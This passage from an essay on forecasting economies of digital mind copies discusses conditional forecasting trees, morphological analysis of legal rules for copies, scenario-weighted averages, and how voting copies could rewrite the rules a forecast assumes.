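Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, point out another limit in their scenarios for the next round of climate models. All the scenarios assume that climate change does no damage to society, because other researchers will use the results to estimate that damage. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters most in the scenarios with the most warming. Similarly, an assumption that copies leave politics unchanged would be least reliable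 in the scenarios with the most copies.

### Questions that would change the forecast

A forecaster who cannot write down every rule might start with those that would most change the result. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way of finding questions whose answers would most change a forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests this method on the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

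In an interview of about an hour, each participant first estimates the probability of the outcome. They then name events that are at least 10 per cent likely and would change this estimate, and for each event they give a new estimate assuming it happens. The events and the revised probabilities form a tree. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, and wrote 75 questions based on their answers.

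They judged each question by its "value of information", meaning how much somebody would expect the answer to change their estimate. There are several formulas for this, and a simple one is the average size of the change. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that copying will expand the workforce to more than twenty times its original size. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the highest court will let copies keep their wages. If it does, her estimate falls to 15 per cent, and if it does not, her estimate rises to 40 per cent. The expected change is

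0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 percentage points.

A worldwide ban on copying might reduce her estimate from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, but if she gives the ban only a 1 per cent chance, finding out whether it will happen would change her estimate by about 0.6 points on average. She would learn much more by following the court case.

McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to rate some of the new questions alongside popular ones from forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The best new question, about large-scale deaths that AI causes and governments fail to deal with, would resolve 6.34 per cent of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.23 per cent for a popular question about brain emulation. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the sample was small and the forecasters made some of their forecasts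 very quickly. The study measured only how informative the questions were about extinction, so the low score for brain emulation isn't evidence about its importance for wages or elections.

Forecasts about copies would benefit from questions worded as carefully as the researchers worded theirs. One of their questions is whether AI systems will disempower people by administrative means, and they list what would count, such as preventing at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Forecasters could likewise replace "Will AIs get personhood?" with "Before 2040, will a state's highest court rule that a software mind can keep its wages when the owner of its hardware claims them?"

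Trees can also help locate a disagreement. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using the structure of someone else's forecast with your own probabilities. Hanson and Hughes could each estimate how far wages would fall with and without a government-enforced minimum wage for uploads. If their estimates matched, their remaining disagreement would be about the chance of enforcement.

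A conditional probability does not always show what a rule would cause, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require their trees to be causal. A court might let copies keep their wages because the public already sympathised with them, and that sympathy might also lead voters to limit copying. A forecaster could be right to expect fewer copies after the ruling, even if the same ruling would not reduce copying in a less sympathetic country. The method also takes a lot of work, with more than twenty interviews for a single topic.

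### A specification and its alternatives

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, starts from the rules instead of the outcome. An analyst lists the options for each rule, forms every combination and removes those whose options contradict each other. The next table gives a short specification for emulations like Ruth, with two options for every rule except the date.

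| Rule | Baseline | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of personhood | Each instance, which nobody may end against its will | The copy family | None, because other people own the copies |
| Property and debt | Forks divide the forking mind's assets and are jointly liable for its debts; a copy from a file gets a sum set aside when the file was saved, and owes what it borrows | The original keeps everything; a copy owes the loan for its own hardware | Owners hold all assets and debts |
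| Marriage | Both forks stay married for three months, then only by mutual consent; a copy from a file starts unmarried | Only the original stays married | A fork ends the marriage |
| Voting | A copy family shares one vote | Each instance has a vote | Copies have no vote |
| Permission to copy | Minds may copy themselves without tax; nobody may start a file without its subject's consent | The same, with a yearly tax on each copy | Only with a licence |
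| Date | From the start of the first copy until five years have passed or copies are a tenth of all adults, whichever comes first | – | – |

The baseline in the table is one workable choice, not a recommendation. It doesn't cover prison sentences, for example, so a forecast about crime would need another row.

Five rules with three options each give 243 combinations. The analyst can look for contradictions by comparing the options two at a time, which takes 90 comparisons, instead of reading every combination. For example, copies cannot be other people's property and also have debts of their own that a court can enforce against them. If Ruth's copy cannot own anything or appear in court, a lender can sue only the copy's owner. Two of the three options for the property rule give copies such debts, so the analyst strikes out both wherever other people own the copies. This removes 54 combinations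 and leaves 189.

Under Roman law, masters often let slaves run a business with a fund called a peculium, and creditors could sue the master for up to the value of the fund. An owned copy could have debts in this sense. Saying that a copy is owned and has "its own debts" is contradictory only if the phrase means debts that a court enforces against the copy itself.

Comparing options two at a time can also miss conflicts that arise only when three rules are combined. Suppose a town divides a fixed fund of $20 million among its residents, guarantees each of them at least $10,000 a year, and lets anyone make copies of themselves. Any two of these rules can coexist, but with all three, the town can't pay the guaranteed amount once it has more than 2,000 residents.

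A set of rules can be consistent and still be unlikely or foolish. For example, a society could consistently allow unlimited copying and give every instance a vote, although whoever could afford the most copies would win elections. Morphological analysis would keep that combination, so someone would still have to estimate how likely it is.

### Averages of different worlds

If the sets of rules cover every possibility and no two can hold at once, a forecaster can combine them with a standard formula. Let O be an outcome and R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets of rules. Then

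P(O) = Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) × P(O | Rᵢ).

A forecaster can find the overall probability of an outcome by multiplying the probability of each set of rules by the probability of the outcome under those rules, then adding the results. Suppose the law will allow untaxed copying with probability 0.5, tax copies with probability 0.3 and let other people own copies with probability 0.2. If the probability of mass unemployment among humans is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 in those three cases, the overall probability is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.60.

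The same weights can produce a misleading average when the forecast is a quantity. In the invented economy, the workforce stops growing at 16, about 8 and about 44 times its original size in these three cases. The weighted average is

0.5 × 16 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 44 = 19.2.

The average workforce across the three worlds is 19 times its original size, but none of the worlds has a workforce of that size. Enough power stations for the average workforce would supply less than half of what the world of owned copies needs, and more than twice what the world with the tax needs. The averages are also inconsistent with each other, because the average wage is 26, whereas a workforce 19 times its original size would earn a wage of about 23 in this economy.

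A forecast should therefore give the three results and their weights as well as any average. Readers who think ownership of copies is much less likely than the forecast assumes can then change the weights. Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for their climate scenarios, because those probabilities would depend on judgements that researchers in the field do not widely share. That is reasonable when many groups have to use the same scenarios, but an engineer deciding how many power stations to build still needs weights.

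### When copies change the rules

Holding rules fixed may be a mistake if the copies can change them. When the workforce reaches 16 times its original size, 15 of every 16 workers are copies. If they can vote, they can rewrite the property and copying laws that the forecaster assumed, and even without the vote they may strike, bargain or rebel. This problem is more serious than ordinary uncertainty about future legislation because the forecaster is predicting the growth of a population that will have the power to overturn the forecast's assumptions. CBO rarely has this problem, since a tax bill does not create a new majority of voters within ten years.

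A forecaster could respond by specifying only the starting rules. They would work out what follows if, for example, copies own their wages on the day the first one starts, without assuming that the rule will last. This assumption is much easier to defend, but it removes the basis for the figure of 16, since the workforce reaches that size only if the rules last until copying stops.

CBO can tolerate a similar weakness because it updates its budget projections two or three times a year. Laws can change those projections considerably. According to CBO, the 2025 reconciliation act alone added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits, while higher tariffs reduced them by $3.0 trillion. But the American economy grows by only a percentage point or two between updates, whereas output in Hanson's em economy, which doubles every month or so, would grow at least sixteenfold in four months. A forecast for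 that economy could be badly out of date before anyone revised it.

Another response is to model how the rules change. Suppose the law taxes each copy 10 a year and gives each instance a vote. When copying stops, copies hold about seven votes in eight. Each copy has 20 left after paying for hardware and the tax, while an original worker with no capital has about 107, most of it from the tax. If the copies repeal the tax, each has 30 left at first. That makes more copies worth making, and copying continues until the wage falls from 35 to 25, when each copy again has 20 left after paying for hardware. The original workers permanently lose their payments from the tax and have only the wage of 25.

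The result depends on how far ahead the copies look. If they vote for the immediate gain, the workforce grows to 16 times its original size instead of 8 times, and the weighted average rises from about 19 to about 22. If they foresee the new competition, they may leave the tax alone, unless they want more copies of themselves to exist. A forecaster who models the vote has to assume something about the foresight and loyalties of voters who don't yet exist, and these may be harder to predict than the law. Climate researchers have also begun to model political and social change. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* calls this work important but still uses scenarios that make no assumptions about future mitigation policy.

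A forecaster could also shorten the horizon to end the forecast before the copies have much power. The specification does this by stopping when copies make up a tenth of adults. In a town of 1,000 people where the number of copies starts at one and doubles every month, that happens in the seventh month. A limit on numbers is safer than a limit in years, because an em who runs a thousand times as fast as a human experiences ten years in under four days. But the forecast then ends long before wages fall to their lowest level or copies form a majority, the events most people want to know about.

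Even a forecast with a very short horizon can miss changes to the rules that people make in anticipation of digital minds, such as the bans on AI personhood that some American states have already passed.
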